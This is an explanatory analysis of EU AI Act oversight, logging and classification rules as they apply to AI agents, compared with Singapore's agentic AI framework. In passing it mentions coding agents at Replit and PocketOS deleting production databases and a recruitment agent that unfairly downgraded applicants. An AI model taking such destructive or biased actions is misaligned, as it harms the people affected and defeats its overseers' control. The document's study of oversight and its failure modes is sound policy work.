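Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the current text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

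- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Oversight measures for a high-risk AI system must suit its risks, autonomy and context. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight the system needs, although it does not determine whether the system is high-risk.

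Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is also modest. A provider might meet its wording with training material and an on-screen warning, but people who know about a bias can still have it. The article sets no limit on the share of errors an overseer may miss.

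Article 26, reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

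### What "reverse" covers

Article 14 gives overseers the ability to reverse a system's output. The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Reversing one of these does not necessarily restore what followed from it. Suppose the shop advertises a job and lets an agent handle the applications:

1. On Monday the agent ranks 200 applicants, shortlists 12 and emails rejections to the other 188.
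2. On Thursday the owner notices that the agent marked down everyone with a career break. She corrects the ranking, which puts five of the rejected applicants on the shortlist.
3. By then, two of the five have accepted other jobs.

The ranking is now right, so the owner has reversed the output. She can compensate three of the five applicants with an apology and an interview, but she cannot give the other two the chance they lost. Article 14 does not require her to contact any of them, but they may have a claim under other law, such as discrimination law.

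When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the Act bars it from treating an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Article 14 has no similar rule for systems already on the list.

Write staging would make the power to reverse more useful. If the recruitment agent held its rejections as drafts until Friday, the owner would make Thursday's correction before any applicant had heard from the shop.

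Stopping an agent raises a similar difficulty. If the owner presses the stop button after 90 of the 188 rejections have gone out, some applicants have an answer and others don't, and it is unclear whether that counts as a safe state. A machine can often halt in a known position, but an agent may stop partway through a series of changes in other people's systems. A provider could at least have the agent list its completed and unfinished steps when it halts.

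### What Article 12 requires in a log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For each use, the log must include the start and end times, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The provider of a recruitment agent might log the ranking and the time, but not the version of the job description the agent used.

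Article 12 does not mention undo either. It does not expressly require logs to include the earlier state of a changed record or the reference number needed to cancel a payment.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

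If the recruitment agent logs a rejection on 10 January 2028, the entry must be kept until at least 10 July 2028, assuming the six-month minimum starts when the entry is made. For a shop that recruits twice a year, six months covers only one or two rounds of hiring, which may be too few to reveal a bias. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which supports keeping recruitment logs longer, but it gives no figure beyond six months.

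Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and a separate model supplier may hold the text of the model's reasoning. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with such suppliers covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider that wants the model's reasoning available for audits should include access to it in that agreement.

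### A recruitment agent and a coding agent

The difference in treatment is clearest when the two agents use the same model and have the same freedom to act.

| | Agent that ranks job applicants | Agent that edits a company's code |
|---|---|---|
| On the high-risk list | Yes, because it evaluates candidates | Not for ordinary software work |
| Human oversight under Article 14 | Required | Not required |
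| Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Required | Not required |
| Telling the people affected | The deployer must tell applicants that it uses the system | No such duty under Article 26 |
| Reporting serious incidents under Article 26 | The deployer must report to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Not required |

Ranking applicants by their skills and experience almost certainly counts as profiling, so the recruitment agent could not use the exemption for low-risk systems. Having a recruiter approve every ranking would not change this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft Commission guidelines, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid the classification. The shop would not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, because for recruitment that duty falls only on public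 bodies and private companies that provide public services.

The high-risk rules would not apply to the coding agent even if it deleted a production database, as the agents at Replit and PocketOS did. Article 14 would not require a stop button and Article 12 would not require a log, though a company may have other legal duties to protect its data. The high-risk rules would not apply to the shop's refund agent either.

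This can change if the agent is used differently. If the company uses the coding agent to evaluate its programmers' performance, that is a listed employment use. If the agent writes software for a power station, the agent is probably not a safety component, but the finished software might be a high-risk system if it uses AI to perform a safety function.

### General-purpose agents and the provider's description

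Many agents can both edit code and read job applications, so their classification depends on the purpose the provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment would not be enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

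Suppose the provider does exclude recruitment clearly and consistently, but the shop uses the agent to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25, the shop has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A small shop could take on these duties by typing one request, and would have little chance of fulfilling them.

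### Unsettled questions about agents

The draft guidelines would also stop a provider from avoiding the rules by dividing the work. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission would assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. If one agent collects applications, a second scores them and a third writes to the candidates, the provider could not treat the first and third as harmless office tools, because all three serve recruitment.

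These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines cover only classification, so they do not explain how an agent should meet Articles 12 and 14. For instance, it is unclear whether the output that an overseer must be able to reverse includes every tool call or only the agent's final decision. The Digital Omnibus added a requirement that the Commission issue guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26.

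Technical standards could settle some of the details, but the European Commission says the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. The standards will be voluntary, but authorities will presume that a provider that follows them complies with the requirements they cover. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline on human oversight, although a national guideline cannot settle the meaning of an EU law.

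The Digital Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code identifies which technologies a body is competent to assess, but it creates no oversight or logging duty for agents.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can cite the human overseer as proof that a system is safe. The vendor and the agency can also shift the blame to the overseer when something goes wrong.

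Green wants institutions to bear the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. This supports the first part of his argument, at least for quick approvals of single commands. Recruiters have different skills and may have more time, so their miss rate could be much lower, but the Act doesn't require anyone to measure it.

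A defender of the Act could reply that the law can require the conditions for good oversight. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the Commission's proposal for placing little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. It also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, since the provider must separately manage risks, test the system and declare its accuracy. A provider therefore can't excuse an inaccurate recruitment agent on the grounds that a recruiter checks its work.

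This reply answers the criticism that human oversight legitimises flawed systems better than it answers the criticism that people can't do the job. Training is easy to document, but a certificate doesn't show that a recruiter notices bad rankings. Recruiters may also have formal authority but be reluctant to use it if a manager criticises them for slowing down the process. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics set in advance, but it doesn't explicitly require testing the system and its overseer together.

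A company could run such a test by planting 40 fictitious applications with deliberately wrong scores among the real ones and counting how many the recruiter corrects. If she corrects ten, her miss rate is 75%, and the company should not count her review as strong protection. It could give her more time or better information and test her again. If the rate stayed high, Green's argument would be a reason to withdraw the agent rather than keep the recruiter as a formality. Requiring such tests would address much of his objection, though not his demand for public approval.

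### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance specifically for organisations that build their own agents or buy them from others. The framework bases an agent's risk on factors that include the range of actions it can take, whether those actions are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. It therefore clearly covers the coding agent that falls outside the EU's high-risk rules.

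| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Oversight suited to the risk, with a fixed checkpoint only for remote biometric identification | Human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Limits on access | No specific limits on an agent's tools | Limits on tools and outside systems, with an identity and access controls for each agent |
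| Accountability | Legal duties for providers and deployers | Clear responsibilities for staff, vendors and users |
| Checking the overseers | Competence, training and authority required | Regular audits of whether human oversight still works |
| Status | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary |

IMDA acknowledges that people cannot continuously oversee every agent's work at scale, so it reserves human approval for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. A company following this advice would have required a person's approval before an agent deleted a production database, and might have limited the agent to a test environment. The audits IMDA recommends also come closer than Article 14 to what Green asks for, because they check whether oversight works, not just whether someone is responsible for it.

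All of the framework's recommendations are voluntary, including the checkpoints, access limits, audits and division of responsibilities. However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If a Singapore shop skips the recommended checkpoint and its agent wrongly deletes customers' records, the shop has not broken a rule by ignoring the framework, but it may still be liable for the loss under other law.

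According to Baker McKenzie (2026), IMDA's May 2026 update to the framework added practices for dealing with automation bias and agents from outside suppliers, along with case studies of organisations that have applied the framework. The case studies can help other companies design their own checkpoints, but they don't show much about how many companies follow the advice, because organisations that volunteer their experience are unlikely to be typical.
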